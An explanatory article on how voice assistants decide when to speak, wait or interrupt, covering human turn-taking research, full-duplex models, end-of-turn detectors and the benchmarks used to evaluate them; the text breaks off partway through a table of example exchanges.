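# When a voice assistant should speak, wait or interrupt

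## How people take turns, and how voice assistants do

Turn-taking is how people in a conversation settle who speaks when. Voice assistants, the AI systems that people talk to and that answer aloud, also have to take turns. Until recently, most did this crudely, by waiting for the user to go silent and then replying. Newer assistants run on full-duplex models, which take in and produce audio at the same time, so they can start talking, stay quiet, murmur "mhmm" or interrupt at any moment. Whether they pick the right moment is partly a question of engineering and partly one of AI alignment, the field concerned with whether AI systems do what people want and what is good for them, because "the right moment" can mean several things that sometimes conflict.

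Someone cleaning a bathroom tells a voice assistant that scrubbing didn't work. She starts to say what she'll do next, then pauses for two seconds to look along the shelf. An assistant that answers during the pause interrupts her. She then says she'll mix the bleach with the vinegar, shut the door to keep the smell in, and do the corners while it soaks. Bleach and vinegar together give off chlorine gas. A warning is most useful in the next few seconds, but she may still be talking throughout them. Making the assistant slower to speak would help it wait through her pause but would also delay the warning.

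### The rules people follow

The standard account of how people take turns in conversation is *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), by the sociologists Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, who worked from tape recordings of ordinary talk. They observed that people overwhelmingly talk one at a time, and that overlaps are common but short. Unlike in a formal debate, nobody fixes the order of speakers or the length of their turns in advance, so people have to settle who speaks next after each turn.

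Their account starts with the units that people build turns from. A turn, meaning a stretch of talk by one speaker up to the point where another takes over, can consist of a sentence, a clause, a phrase or a single word; "What?" will do. Someone who gets the floor, the right to be the one speaking, is entitled at first to one such unit. The place where listeners could hear that unit as finished is a possible completion point. (Conversation analysts say "transition-relevance place".) Three options apply there, in this order:

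1. If the current speaker has selected the next one, for instance by putting a question to somebody by name, that person has the right and the duty to speak, and nobody else does.
2. If the current speaker has selected no one, anybody else may self-select, that is, start without being asked. Whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody self-selects, the current speaker may go on, but need not.

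When the speaker continues, the same options apply again at each subsequent possible completion point until someone else takes over.

Because the rules apply in order, a speaker who wants to choose the next speaker has to do it before the unit ends, since after that anyone may start. A listener who wants the floor has to start promptly, since the speaker may otherwise continue. Because the first to start gets the turn, listeners have a reason to start as early as they can, which produces brief overlaps at the ends of turns. In one of the recordings, a caller who is asked "What's yer name again please sir" gives his name over the end of the question, which could have ended before "please sir". The rules therefore keep most gaps and overlaps short and close to completion points.

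The cleaner's two-second silence is an easy case on this account. She broke off in the middle of a clause, so she had not reached a possible completion point and nobody else had gained the right to start. Such silences are common in real conversation. One speaker transcribed by Sacks and colleagues, telling a story about a card game, reaches the end of a clause, waits half a second, adds "But uhm" and then pauses for another second and a half. A listener who knows English can tell from the "But" that she has more to say.

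The bleach example is harder. "I'll mix the bleach with the vinegar" is a complete sentence, so a quick enough assistant could take the next turn right after it without breaking a rule, although the speaker's intonation would probably signal that the list had more items. Sacks and colleagues also observed that people prefer to raise trouble with hearing or understanding directly after the turn that caused it, which gives a correction a natural place. But the rules don't rank reasons for speaking, so a warning about poison gas gets no priority over a remark about the tiles, and an assistant could follow the rules exactly and still stay silent through the whole plan.

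*Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) tested the 1974 account on 348 American telephone conversations, about 38 hours of talk. One person was speaking alone for 77 per cent of the time, nobody for 19.2 per cent, and both at once for 3.8 per cent. About 30 per cent of the changes of speaker involved some overlap, most often of around a tenth of a second. "Common but brief" is a fair description of these overlaps. Average timing varies between languages and between speakers, but within a fairly narrow range.

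### Predicting the end of a turn

To start at a possible completion point without leaving a gap, a listener has to predict when that point will come. The rules depend on this skill but don't explain it. Sacks and colleagues called it projection. From the words so far, listeners work out what kind of unit the speaker is producing and roughly what it will take to finish it. For example, when a sentence opens with "if", listeners can expect a second clause. In their 1974 paper, Sacks and colleagues left linguists to work out how people do this. Their main evidence for projection was that next speakers so often start on time.

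People must begin preparing a reply while the other person is still talking, because the silence between turns is usually too short to prepare even one word. This silence, called a gap, most often lasts about 200 milliseconds, whereas preparing a word takes about 600. The second figure comes from experiments in which people name pictures. Drawing on a survey of those experiments, Levinson and Torreira divide it into 175 ms to settle on the concept, 75 to find the word, 80 to retrieve its sounds, 125 to arrange them in syllables and 145 to ready the mouth. Three-word utterances take about 900 ms to prepare, and a sentence describing a simple scene takes about 1,500.

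Conversation might prime the right words and so let people speak sooner than they do in these picture-naming experiments. But most of the experiments had already familiarised people with the pictures, so the figures include some priming. The stages that take up most of the time, which involve sound and articulation, are also probably the hardest to shorten.

The speech researchers Mattias Heldner and Jens Edlund raised a more serious objection. They pointed out that gapless transitions, under 10 ms, make up less than 1 per cent of the total, and that 41 to 45 per cent of the intervals between speakers are longer than 200 ms. In those longer intervals, they argued, people have time simply to notice that the other person has stopped. Levinson and Torreira replied that a listener needs about 200 ms to recognise silence as silence, because ordinary consonants such as "t" and "k" contain silences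 nearly that long. Choosing between even two prepared responses then takes about 350 ms. Someone reacting to silence would therefore take about 550 ms to start speaking, but 70 to 82 per cent of transitions are over within 500 ms. Their reply seems right for most transitions, though they accept that in the slow minority people may well be reacting without predicting anything.

Laboratory experiments suggest that listeners use words, melody and rhythm to predict when a turn will end. In one Dutch experiment, people pressed a button when they expected a recorded turn to end. They did as well as before when the experimenters flattened the pitch, but clearly worse when the experimenters masked the words. In a later study, the experimenters took the word "student" from the end of one question and spliced it into a longer question that continued past that word, and many listeners pressed too early.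 Other researchers recorded the brain activity of people answering quiz questions, some of which gave away the answer early (by mentioning "007" near the start) and some only at the end. Signs of speech planning appeared within half a second of the answer becoming available, whether or not the question had finished. In the two-stage model that Levinson and Torreira build from these findings, the listener first works out what the speaker is doing and prepares a reply, then waits for cues that the turn is ending before saying it.

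A slow reply can also suggest reluctance. Gaps of 700 ms or more tend to come before answers that the other person will not like. In one recorded call, a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence, and answers himself, "Probably not." Those studies did not test whether listeners hear the same reluctance in a machine's silence, but a human-sounding voice encourages them to.

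### Three ways to build a voice assistant

Engineers have had to approximate this timing with systems that mostly could not predict anything. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) illustrates three successive designs with the company's own products.

The oldest design is a chain, or cascade, of separate models. A speech-to-text model transcribes what the user said, a large language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a text-to-speech model reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. Each model adds delay. The transcript also omits how the user said things, including the tone and pacing that human listeners use to tell whether a speaker has finished a sentence or paused partway through.

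The next design replaces the chain with one model that takes in audio and produces audio. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which used this design, answered faster and kept details that a transcript loses, but it still worked in discrete turns and needed a separate component for end-of-turn detection. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes these turn detectors as tiny models with a difficult task. If the detector decides too early, the assistant cuts the user off, and if it decides too late, the assistant feels sluggish. The large model could not start work until the detector had decided that the turn was over.

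If the detector waits for 700 ms of silence, every reply arrives at least that late, in the range where people expect a "no". If it waits for only 300 ms, it will interrupt anyone who stops to think for longer than that. Adjusting the threshold cannot solve both problems, because pauses (silences inside one speaker's turn) are on average about 140 ms longer than the gaps between turns, according to figures that Levinson and Torreira cite. Human listeners mostly don't need to wait for silence. Some detectors do better by using the meaning of the words as well as the silence, but the division of labour stays the same.

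A turn-based assistant also can't interrupt the user to warn her about the bleach. Even if its model could identify the chlorine risk, it doesn't start composing a response while she is speaking. It can warn her only after the detector judges that she has finished.

A full-duplex model removes the detector. It receives and outputs audio continuously, and the model itself sets the timing. *FLM-Audio* (2025), a paper on one such chatbot, distinguishes two methods. One interleaves short slices of what the model hears and says in a single sequence, alternating too quickly for the user to notice. The other, which the paper calls native full duplex, processes the channels in parallel at every time step.

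Moshi, released in 2024 by the Paris laboratory Kyutai, is the clearest example of the side-by-side kind. Its audio encoder cuts sound into 80 ms frames and turns each into a handful of discrete codes, much as a language model turns text into tokens. The model keeps one stream of frames for the user's voice, another for its own, and a text stream for the words it is about to say. Every 80 ms, it predicts its own next frame from everything so far in these streams. If u stands for the user's frames and m for the model's, it draws m(t) from a probability distribution that depends on m(1) to m(t−1) and u(1) to u(t−1).

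Moshi has to produce output at every step, so to stay quiet it must keep predicting codes that decode into near-silence. The cleaner's two-second pause contains 25 steps. If the model had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly starting to talk at each step, and the steps were independent, it would stay quiet through the whole pause only 78 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 25). To stay quiet through 95 per cent of such pauses, it would need an error rate of about 0.2 per cent per step. These figures are only a rough guide because real steps are not independent. A model that has just treated the user as thinking will probably do so again at the next step. Still, they show why a full-duplex model has to learn to wait, whereas a silence timer does so automatically.

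This design lets Moshi respond quickly and speak at any time. Kyutai reported a delay of about 200 ms in practice, which is close to the usual gap between turns in human conversation, but this measures how fast Moshi can respond, not how well it picks its moment. Because the model is always listening and producing output, it can say "mhmm" while the user is talking, or interrupt. It interrupts when it predicts speech frames while the user's stream is still full of speech, so interruption needs no separate mechanism.

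### What the deployed systems do

OpenAI brought this approach to a mass audience with GPT-Live, which it began rolling out to ChatGPT users worldwide on 8 July 2026. At the time, more than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation. OpenAI says the model decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call on a tool. It can acknowledge what the user is saying and stay quiet while they think.

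GPT-Live also uses separate models for conversation and harder questions. A voice model keeps the conversation going while a larger model, GPT-5.5 at launch, works on the harder questions in the background. Uberti and Malkani explain that audio travels on its own fast path, so a slow web search delays only its own result, not the audio. The system also prepares the background model at the start of the session to save time later. They concede that there is still a limit to how long a delay the voice model can hide.

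This arrangement works well for chit-chat but is a problem in the bathroom example, because the model that controls the timing is not the one that does the hardest reasoning. If only the larger model could identify a danger, the voice model would first have to detect signs of it, then send a query and wait for the answer before giving a warning. The voice model would probably recognise the danger of mixing bleach and vinegar unaided, since it is well known, but it might miss a bad combination of prescription drugs.

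ChatGPT still needs turns, because its on-screen transcript and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems require separate messages from user and assistant. A server therefore reconstructs turns from the continuous sound. It works out who has the floor, keeps the newest message provisional, and finalises it once one speaker has held the floor for long enough. A passing "mm hmm" from the assistant should not necessarily become a separate message, but a substantive interjection often should. The software therefore has to distinguish a bid for the turn from a backchannel, a short sound that shows listening without claiming the floor. Its record of who was speaking may change a moment later.

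Alibaba's Qwen group released a comparable model, Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, on 30 November 2026. According to *千问发布全双工语音模型Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), the model places two streams on one timeline, the user's speech and a running record of whether the model itself is speaking. It decides jointly what to say and when to say it, and can use context to correct its timing after it stops by mistake or cuts in. Like GPT-Live, it passes slow tasks to a background model and keeps talking. In tests of smooth handovers, it took the turn in 99.2 per cent of cases, and when users merely murmured agreement, it kept talking in 96.9 per cent. Both figures are for fairly clean situations and don't cover cases such as a user who is about to hurt herself.

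A "full-duplex" connection carries audio both ways at once, as a telephone does, but a voice assistant that uses one may still rely on a detector or the developer to decide when the user has finished speaking. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Audio real-time voice model* documents a separate product that works this way. Developers can choose to detect turns by sound, detect them by meaning, or mark them by hand.

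Google has pushed hardest on speed. It launched Gemini 4 Live on 2 December 2026, and Li and Crew (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, present it as faster and more natural, with a new feature called proactive video. According to McNeal (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times*, the model cuts response times by more than a factor of three. Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* includes Google's complaint that fast voice models struggle with complex requests, while more capable ones leave callers in awkward silence or listening to repeated fillers. This is a real problem, and faster replies do bring the gap closer to the human 200 ms. But speed doesn't help the assistant decide when to speak, and if the user hasn't finished, a faster reply only interrupts them sooner. The decision is simpler in translation, because a translator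 who talks over the speaker is doing the job and not competing for the floor. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* explains that this earlier model does not wait for the speaker to finish.

### Four standards for good timing

Once a model can speak at any moment, someone has to decide which moments are good. There are at least four ways to decide, and they give different answers often enough to need separate names.

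One standard judges a model's timing by how closely it matches that of human listeners, using recorded conversations that show when they start, wait, acknowledge or cut in. This standard is appealing because there is a great deal of recorded talk and half a century of research on how to describe it. But people's timing is not always worth copying. They sometimes talk over each other out of impatience, or keep quiet about a friend's mistake out of embarrassment.

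Another is what the user prefers, meaning the timing that people choose or rate more highly when they try the alternatives. OpenAI compared GPT-Live with its predecessor partly in this way, by having testers judge conversations of five to ten minutes for interruptions and flow. Users might prefer timing that differs from how people talk to each other, such as an assistant that never interrupts.

Users can also tell an assistant how to behave. OpenAI promises that ChatGPT Voice will stay quiet and listen if users ask it to. Such an instruction overrides ordinary turn-taking, because the assistant must stay silent even when a speaker reaches a point where anyone else would be free to start talking. What users ask for can also differ from what they prefer. A person may ask for silence and find ten minutes later that she does not like it. It can also be unclear how far an instruction extends,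 such as whether "just listen for a bit" rules out a warning about bleach.

The last standard is what serves the user, including her safety, her health, whether she learns what she set out to learn, and how she is doing a month later. It matters most and is the hardest to measure, because it depends on consequences that the conversation doesn't show. It is also the most dangerous standard to let a machine apply without limits. Even if it were usually right, an assistant would be unbearable if it interrupted people for their own good whenever it judged that it knew better.

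All four standards call for waiting during the cleaner's pause, but they can conflict over whether to interrupt her about the bleach. Most people in the room would shout. She might be irritated at the interruption and grateful a second later, so her stated preference would depend on when someone asked her. If she had told the assistant to keep quiet, following her request would mean staying silent, while serving her interests would mean speaking. A designer who has measured only one of the four standards will not see the conflict.

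The alignment problem is the gap between the standard a developer can measure and the one that matters at a given moment. A model that learns its timing from recordings learns what people do, and one that learns from users' ratings learns what users prefer. Neither source contains many dangerous situations, such as those involving bleach. In ordinary talk, people who break off mid-clause are nearly always just thinking, and it is nearly always better not to interrupt. A model can therefore score very well on everyday conversation with almost no evidence about the rare occasions when waiting politely is a mistake.

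## Pauses: deciding whether a speaker has finished

A silence is a pause if the same person speaks next and a gap if someone else does, so the two can sound exactly alike. When the cleaner goes quiet for two seconds at the shelf, a listener has to decide whether to speak before anyone knows which it is. If an assistant answers too early, the transcript will show a gap, which can look like an ordinary change of speaker unless the cleaner protests or talks over the assistant.

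The length of a silence doesn't help much in telling whether a speaker has finished, since pauses within a turn tend to be longer than gaps between speakers. *TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30 hours of two-person conversation between voice actors, with three annotators labelling every stretch of speech. The median pause lasted 0.51 seconds. The median gap, excluding the many handovers in which the next speaker started early, lasted 0.38 seconds. An older collection of American telephone calls gave almost the same figures, 0.51 and 0.36.

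Excluding interruptions, the next speaker in these recordings started a median of 151 milliseconds before the current turn ended, so there was often no silence to interpret. None of the 14 systems that Jiang and colleagues tested came close to this timing without also reacting to a great many pauses.

### The silence timer

The simplest turn detectors use a voice activity detector (VAD), which continually checks whether the audio contains speech, and time the silence after speech stops. This works to some extent because a speaker who has only paused will start talking again without a reply, whereas the silence after a finished turn lasts until the machine replies. If the machine waits long enough, nearly all pauses will end before it speaks.

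*TurnGPT* (Ekstedt and Skantze, 2020) gave 700 ms as a typical setting for the silence timer, which treats a speaker's turn as finished after a fixed length of silence. The method is still widely used. In OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, the silence timer is the default, and the sample configuration sets it to 500 ms. *TamilEOT* (2026), a paper on detecting turn ends in Tamil phone calls, calls the timer "a single dial with two bad ends" because a short setting can interrupt speakers who have only paused, while a long one delays the reply.

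A made-up example shows how bad the extremes are. Suppose the lengths of a speaker's pauses follow an exponential distribution, in which short pauses are common and longer ones increasingly rare. If the mean pause is m seconds, the share longer than t seconds is e^(−t/m). A timer set to t seconds cuts the speaker off during exactly those pauses. Suppose also that one speaker has a mean pause of 0.6 seconds, another has a mean of 1.2 seconds, and each pauses three times in a turn.

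| Illustrative figures | Mean pause 0.6 s | Mean pause 1.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses that a 1 s timer cuts off | 19% | 43% |
| Three-pause turns that it cuts at least once | 47% | 82% |
| Timer needed to cut only 5% of such turns | 2.4 s | 4.9 s |

The second row follows from the first. The quicker speaker gets through one pause without being interrupted 81 per cent of the time, but through three only 53 per cent (0.81 cubed). Every reply to a finished turn also arrives at least a second late.

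Real pauses need not follow this curve, and they are not independent, since someone trying to remember a name may pause several times in a row. But the two speakers are not extreme. An exponential distribution with the median that Jiang and colleagues measured would have a mean of about 0.74 seconds, which is between the two speakers' means. No single timer suits both, because one that is tolerable for the quicker speaker interrupts the slower one in most turns, and one long enough for the slower speaker makes every exchange with the quicker one drag. People who stutter or speak slowly fare worst.

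One remedy is to let the timer adapt. LiveKit, which makes tools for building voice agents, has an optional setting that keeps a running average of the silences in a session and uses it to adjust the delay within fixed limits. After a few exchanges, this should help with a speaker who is slow throughout. It can't do much for someone whose pauses vary within a single turn, and the default upper limit of 3 seconds is well short of what the slower speaker in the example would need.

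### Detectors that use words and intonation

A better remedy is to use what came before the silence. Ekstedt and Skantze did this with words alone in TurnGPT. They further trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on dialogue transcripts in which a special token marked each change of speaker. The model learned to predict that token like any other word, so after each word it gives a probability that the speaker will change there. People therefore don't have to mark possible completion points by hand. The transcripts show only where somebody did take over, not everywhere somebody could have, but the model will give a high probability after any kind of phrase that is often followed by a takeover.

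An example from the TurnGPT paper shows what the model has to detect. One person mentions meeting somebody in the park yesterday, and the other asks "when will you meet again". The question is already grammatical at "when will you meet", so linguists would call it syntactically complete. It is probably not yet pragmatically complete, because the two have already met and the point of the question is still to come. Similarly, "yesterday" at the start of a story is incomplete, whereas "tomorrow" in answer to the question is a whole turn. TurnGPT distinguished these cases. An older kind of neural network, trained on the same data, gave a fairly high probability of a change of speaker after "yesterday" and after "when will you meet".

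TurnGPT reached a balanced accuracy of 0.823 on transcripts of spontaneous speech and 0.913 on dialogues between users and assistants. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real handovers that the model found and the share of other places that it correctly ruled out, so guessing would give 0.5. Both scores are slightly inflated because Ekstedt and Skantze chose the probability threshold that gave each model its best score on the test data. The model did better when it could see earlier turns, and worst when it saw only the current one.

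The words alone don't always show whether a speaker has finished, and a larger language model doesn't solve this. LiveKit's *Solving end-of-turn detection* gives the example of a customer who says "I would like to order one large pizza" and stops. She may be done, or she may be about to add garlic bread, and the transcript is the same either way. A human listener would go by her intonation, since a fall in pitch suggests that she has finished and a rise suggests that there is more to come.

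Voice Activity Projection, which Ekstedt and Skantze introduced in 2022, uses the audio of both speakers to continuously predict which of them will be talking over the next moments. Nobody has to label the training data, because the rest of the recording shows who spoke next. When the predicted chance that the current speaker will keep talking drops, the system can reply without waiting for silence. In *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction*, Skantze and Irfan (2025) replaced the usual silence rule in a talking robot with both models.

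Most current detectors still wait for a silence but use other evidence to decide how long to wait. OpenAI's "semantic" mode estimates the probability that the user is done and waits longer when that probability is low. Developers can also set it to respond sooner or wait longer. LiveKit's current detector uses the user's audio, how long the user has been talking and the agent's last message. The agent's message matters because "Seven" is a full answer to "How many guests?" but only the beginning of a phone number. At launch, the detector used only the current turn, which LiveKit presented as an advantage, but the company has since given the full model the agent's last message.

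Jiang and colleagues tested several kinds of detectors on the same recordings. They counted a detection if it came between 0.25 seconds before a turn ended and 3 seconds after.

| System | Turn ends detected | Pauses mistaken for turn ends | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, silence timer | 95.5% | 52.5% | 282 ms |
| OpenAI, semantic mode | 30.3% | 1.8% | 793 ms |
| Smart Turn v3 | 75.2% | 4.7% | 1,017 ms |
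| Voice Activity Projection | 84.5% | 5.5% | 368 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1,234 ms |

The two OpenAI modes differ only in how they detect the end of a turn. The timer reacts to more than half of all pauses. The semantic mode almost never does, but it fails to detect seven in ten turn ends within the 3 seconds allowed. Smart Turn, an open model that judges completion from a few seconds of sound, falls between them. Gemini's delay is not quite comparable because it includes the time to compose a reply and send it over the network. Voice Activity Projection has the best balance, which is impressive for a four-year-old design. Some of its lead may come from how the systems were compared, because Jiang and colleagues retrained the ones they could on 104 hours of similar conversation and ran the commercial ones without retraining.

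Studies disagree about whether words help. Sharon, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Less can be More*, trained one small classifier on different combinations of sound, intonation and text, keeping everything else fixed. Sound and intonation together did best, with 7.8 per cent false alarms at a median delay of 400 ms. Adding text produced more premature detections and no gain. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026), a study of Turkish, cites earlier research in which a combination of cues was more reliable than any one of them. Both could be right, as the pizza order suggests. Words are good evidence that a turn is unfinished when a clause or half a phone number is missing, but a complete sentence is poor evidence that the turn is over. People often add to a complete sentence, so a detector that takes one as a signal to start will start too soon.

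LiveKit says it now considers end-of-turn detection solved for agents built with its tools. On its own benchmark, its detector wrongly cut in 9.9 per cent of the time when allowed an average delay of 300 ms, and 4.5 per cent of the time at 600 ms. Its competitors did worse on the same test. As with older methods, reducing interruptions still means waiting longer, but the detector interrupts much less often for the same delay.

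### Takeover rate

Full-duplex models have no detector to test, so researchers have to judge them by their audio output. The usual measure is the takeover rate, from *Full-Duplex-Bench* (Lin, Lian and colleagues, 2025). It is the share of test cases in which the model takes over when played a recording of a user. Silence and backchannels don't count as takeovers, but any other speech does. The paper defines a backchannel as a sound shorter than one second with fewer than two words.

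The ideal rate is 0 in the pause test, where the user stops and then continues, and 1 in the turn-end test, where the user has finished. The pause test has 137 artificial examples and 216 excerpts from Candor, a collection of recorded conversations, each with a pause of 0.4 to 1.0 seconds. The turn-end test has 119 Candor excerpts, chosen for gaps of under 0.4 seconds between speakers, and each ends with 5 seconds of added silence to give the model time to respond. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), a paper from November, still uses the same sets of excerpts.

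Neither number is much use alone. In the original results, Moshi took over at 94 per cent of turn ends but also in 98 per cent of the recorded pauses, so it hardly distinguished between them. The version of Gemini Live that Lin and colleagues tested took over in 31 per cent of the pauses and at 66 per cent of the turn ends, with an average delay of 1.3 seconds.

Newer models do much better. In a later comparison on the same benchmark, the model Lychee-FD began speaking at 98 per cent of turn ends and at only 10 per cent of the artificial pauses, though it took 0.84 seconds to respond.

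No target pause in the recorded set lasts more than a second, and every turn end is followed by 5 seconds of silence. Because these lengths are fixed, a plain timer set to 1.1 seconds could come close to a perfect score on both recorded tests while ignoring what the speaker says, even though it would have interrupted the cleaner at the shelf. The tests would show its weakness only in the delay, and even that would be shorter than Gemini Live's average, before counting the time needed to compose a reply.

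TurnBench has a different version of this problem, because it counts any detection within three seconds of the end of a turn as a success. A false alarm counts only if it occurs during a pause, so a system that always waits for a second can't fail on pauses shorter than that, which most pauses are. Jiang and colleagues report the delays, but their leaderboard ranks systems by the share of turn ends detected, with a limit on false alarms. This gives developers a reason to build systems that wait longer, even ones too slow for pleasant conversation.

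Full-Duplex-Bench averages delay only over the cases in which the model took over, so a model that answers the obvious turn ends and misses the rest can look fast. *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026) points out that the official script records a delay of zero whenever the model starts before the marked end of the turn, so a model that talks over the user's last words gets the same delay as one that starts exactly on time.

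The test set-up can affect the result more than the model does. *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2026) reports a takeover rate of 0.445 for an unmodified Moshi on the same artificial pauses where Lin and colleagues got 0.985. Ohashi and colleagues had added some silence before the user's speech, because Moshi tends to open a conversation with a phrase of its own. Some of the takeovers in the original results were probably these opening phrases.

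Lin and colleagues call their measures descriptive and leave developers to decide which behaviour is desirable. They have not linked takeover rates to user preferences. In the recorded tests, the correct answer is based on what the people in the recordings did next, so a good score is direct evidence of matching human timing, the first of the four standards, but only indirect evidence of meeting the other three.

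### What fast conversations teach a model

Training data can make a model reply sooner or wait longer. *Full-Duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (Chen, Ku and colleagues, October 2026) gives an unusually clean demonstration of this. Its model, NVIDIA's Diffuplex, decides when to speak separately from what to say. Every 80 ms, one part of the model picks one of four states: keep listening, start speaking, keep speaking or stop. When it picks "start speaking", another part composes the reply.

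They trained the timing part on 120 hours of artificial conversations, which have clearly marked turns and pauses, and 70 hours of recorded ones. Then they trained a second version on the same data plus the Fisher corpus, a large collection of telephone calls between strangers who alternate quickly. They kept the part that composes replies fixed in both versions.

| Full-Duplex-Bench result | Without telephone calls | With telephone calls |
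|---|---|---|
| Average delay after a turn end | 0.536 s | 0.396 s |
| Takeovers at turn ends (higher is better) | 100% | 93.3% |
| Takeovers in artificial pauses (lower is better) | 38.0% | 67.9% |
| Takeovers in recorded pauses (lower is better) | 43.1% | 66.7% |

Training on the calls made the model 140 ms faster to respond but much worse at waiting. It also cut the model's delay after a user interrupted, from 0.691 to 0.239 seconds. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between responding quickly and understanding turns. They think fast-paced data trains the model to react to silence itself. They see the same pattern in Moshi and its derivative PersonaPlex, which were both trained on similar calls.

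The second row of the table shows that the model took over less often when the user really had finished. If it had only become more eager, it would have taken over at least as often, so it seems to have become worse at telling a pause from the end of a turn. One plausible explanation is that the people on the telephone answered quickly because they could predict where the other person would stop. Copying their speed without their skill at prediction is risky, because the model then has only the silence to go on.

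The evidence comes from one pair of models, and Chen and colleagues don't state how many hours of calls they added. The trade-off also isn't universal. Nemotron VoiceChat, another NVIDIA model in the same comparison, responded in 0.448 seconds and took over in only 25.5 per cent of recorded pauses, although it missed 18 per cent of turn ends. The calls themselves may not be the cause either, since Ohashi and colleagues trained Moshi on the same corpus with a different method, which rewards waiting, and reduced its takeovers in pauses.

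### When "finished" is hard to define

All of these methods assume that at any moment a speaker either has finished or hasn't, and that the assistant should reply if she has. These assumptions hold less well in four ordinary situations, to different degrees.

A user who says "The car's in the garage until Friday, so..." and stops may be working out what to say next, or she may have finished and be hinting that she needs a lift. OpenAI's semantic mode treats similar speech, such as a sentence that trails off with "uhhm", as probably unfinished, and waits longer. The longer wait suits a user who is still thinking, but a user who was hinting gets a long silence, which between people tends to come before a refusal.

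When someone reads out a card number, it is easier in principle to tell when they have finished, because the listener knows how many digits to expect. But a speaker who reads sixteen digits in groups of four pauses three times, and each pause, as in the timer example, comes after something that could pass for a complete answer. An older LiveKit detector ended the turn after every digit of a phone number, and LiveKit trained its successor to wait for the whole sequence. *Turn Detection*, a guide from the speech-recognition company AssemblyAI, advises developers to raise the minimum silence to one second when they know a number is coming, and to restore it afterwards.

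Such systems still end a turn after a set length of silence, whatever the user has said. By default, AssemblyAI does this after 1.536 seconds, and LiveKit's detector waits at most 2.5 seconds. A user who stops after eight digits to tilt the card towards the light may pause for longer than either limit. The cleaner's two-second pause at the shelf is within LiveKit's limit, but AssemblyAI would end her turn even though her half-finished clause plainly showed that she had more to say.

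Suppose a user says "My mother died on Tuesday" and begins to cry. The sentence is complete and her pitch has fallen, so a good detector will report that her turn is over, and it may well be right. Any of the tests above would count a fluent reply 300 ms later as a success, but it could be dreadful to hear. She might want to go on once she can speak, or want no answer yet, or want only a small sign that the assistant is still listening. End-of-turn detection can establish whether she has stopped talking, but not whether she wants a reply. To score timing by what she intended, evaluators would have to ask her. The 17 labels that Jiang and colleagues gave their annotators include one for laughter and one for awkward silence, but none for crying.

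When a user has walked away, her turn is over and the conversation may be too. *Lapses* (Hoey, 2015) examines silences in which everyone present passes up the chance to speak. People may treat such a lapse as the proper end of the talk, as a silence that is allowed to develop, or as a noticeable absence of something that somebody should have said. An assistant could encounter all three, for example when a user has left the room, is chopping onions with the assistant still on, or is waiting for an answer that never came. These situations may be hard to tell apart from the microphone's audio. Developers handle lapses with a timer separate from end-of-turn detection, such as the "user away" timeout in LiveKit's software. A full-duplex model without such a timer must keep choosing silence for as long as the lapse lasts.

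## Interruptions, overlaps and acknowledgements

A lapse is a period when nobody talks, and an overlap is any period when two people talk at once. An interruption is an overlap in which the second speaker takes or competes for the turn before the first speaker could sound finished. A backchannel, such as "mhmm", often overlaps with the other person's speech too, but it isn't an attempt to take the turn. Since interruptions and backchannels can begin the same way, detecting an overlap isn't enough to tell what the second speaker is doing.

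The words alone may not show whether the user is acknowledging the assistant or starting a turn. *DuplexSLA* (2026), a paper on a full-duplex model, gives an example in which the user says "you are right" while the assistant is talking. If the user then goes quiet, the phrase was a backchannel and the assistant should carry on. If the user continues with "but the project schedule is tight", the phrase was the start of a turn and the assistant should stop. The transcripts are identical until the "but". The model in the example keeps talking through "you are right" and yields shortly after the new statement begins.

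### How people handle overlap

When people talk, their speech overlaps mostly briefly, and much of the overlap falls in predictable places. Jefferson (1984), in *Notes on some orderlinesses of overlap onset*, tried to show that "fixed points" account for an enormous amount of apparently chaotic overlap. An obvious place for overlap is a possible completion point, where the speaker could be finished.

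People often talk over each other without competing for the turn. Schegloff (2000), in *Overlapping talk and the organization of turn-taking for conversation*, set aside four kinds of overlap in which the speakers don't normally compete. Someone may start as the other person is finishing, so the overlap ends by itself. A listener may say "uh huh" to show they know there is more to come. A speaker may let the listener supply a forgotten name or finish a sentence. People also laugh, say goodbye and offer congratulations together, because taking turns would be odd. If an assistant stops halfway through "goodbye" because the user is saying it too, it has mistaken this last kind of overlap for an interruption.

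Any of these can become competitive. Schegloff mostly avoids the word "interruption", which he thinks works badly as a technical term, and argues that people use the same set of practices to end an overlap however it began. Somebody has to stop. Who stops doesn't matter for turn-taking, though it may matter a great deal to the speakers. The person who gives way should break off before a possible completion point, to show that they are stopping because of the overlap. An assistant that finishes its sentence before going quiet hasn't shown that it is giving way.

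One of Schegloff's recordings comes from a car ride home after a family party. Marty has just repeated his wife's complaint that the roast was a little well done. Fred begins with "Uhm" and Anne with "Oh", and these sounds are enough for Marty to expect both of them to disagree. He starts to back down, but cuts himself off and restarts until Fred has finished. He then talks over the rest of Anne's sentence to call the roast a fantastic piece of meat. Although three people are trying to speak, only two overlap for long.

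The four made-up exchanges below apply these distinctions to someone cleaning a kitchen.

| Exchange | Overlap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user says "I need some of that, um, the stuff for limescale". The assistant says "descaler?" over her last words and stops. | Cooperative | She was searching for a word. The assistant supplied it and left her the floor. |
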